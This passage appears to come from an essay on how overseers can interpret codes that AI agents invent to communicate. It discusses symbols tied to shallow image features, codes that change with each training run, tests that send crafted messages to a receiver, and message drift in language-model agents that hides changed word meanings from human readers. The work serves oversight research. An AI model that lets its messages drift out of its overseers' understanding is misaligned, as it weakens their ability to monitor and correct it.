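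The overseer may also have access to the situations but describe them by the wrong attributes. Lazaridou and Baroni report that agents trained to communicate about photographs of some 500 kinds of object could communicate almost as well about patches of random noise. Their symbols evidently referred to shallow visual properties of the images rather than to categories such as "dog" or "car". A person who had matched those symbols to object names might have been right fairly often and still have misunderstood the code. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents in their hardest game, where all the photographs show the same kind of object, similarly used camera angle, background and object size.

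Time is also a constraint. Levy and colleagues found almost no correlation between translation scores for the same photographs across training runs, and they conclude that each run produces its own code. If so, the overseer has to start again whenever someone retrains the agents. An overseer could reasonably spend a week on the code of a system that stays the same for a year, but that work would be useless if the system changed every night.

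A correct reading of the sender's messages can still give a false picture of the system, because the receiver may ignore them. Lazaridou and Baroni therefore separate positive signalling, in which messages carry information about what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages affect the receiver. The most direct way to check a reading is to write messages and see how the receiver responds. In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), one agent guided another through a simulated environment. The researchers related its messages to actions and to features of the surroundings, then sent the second agent sequences of messages that led it along paths the researchers had chosen. If an overseer can predict how an agent will respond to a message it has never received, the reading is probably good enough for predicting the agent's behaviour.

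Agents built on language models would raise a different problem if their messages drifted away from ordinary English. Readers know that they don't understand an invented code. After drift, they would still interpret most words correctly, but nothing in the message would show them which familiar words had changed meaning. Familiar words helped Perkins's players because the words kept their usual meanings. To detect drift, the analyst has to compare a reader's interpretation of a message with what the sender observed and what the receiver did, even when the message seems clear.

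In a useful test of an invented code, the experimenters would choose the reader, the tools and the time limit before anyone sees the messages. The reader would study some messages paired with their meanings, then interpret messages about new combinations in terms of attributes chosen in advance. The same reader should also attempt a plain, a wrapped and a holistic code of the same size, with equally unfamiliar symbols. If the reader fails on the plain code, as most of Perkins's players did with random words, the test was too hard or too short to reveal anything about the agents' code. If the test includes a translator, some of the translations shown should belong to other messages, to check whether the reader notices.
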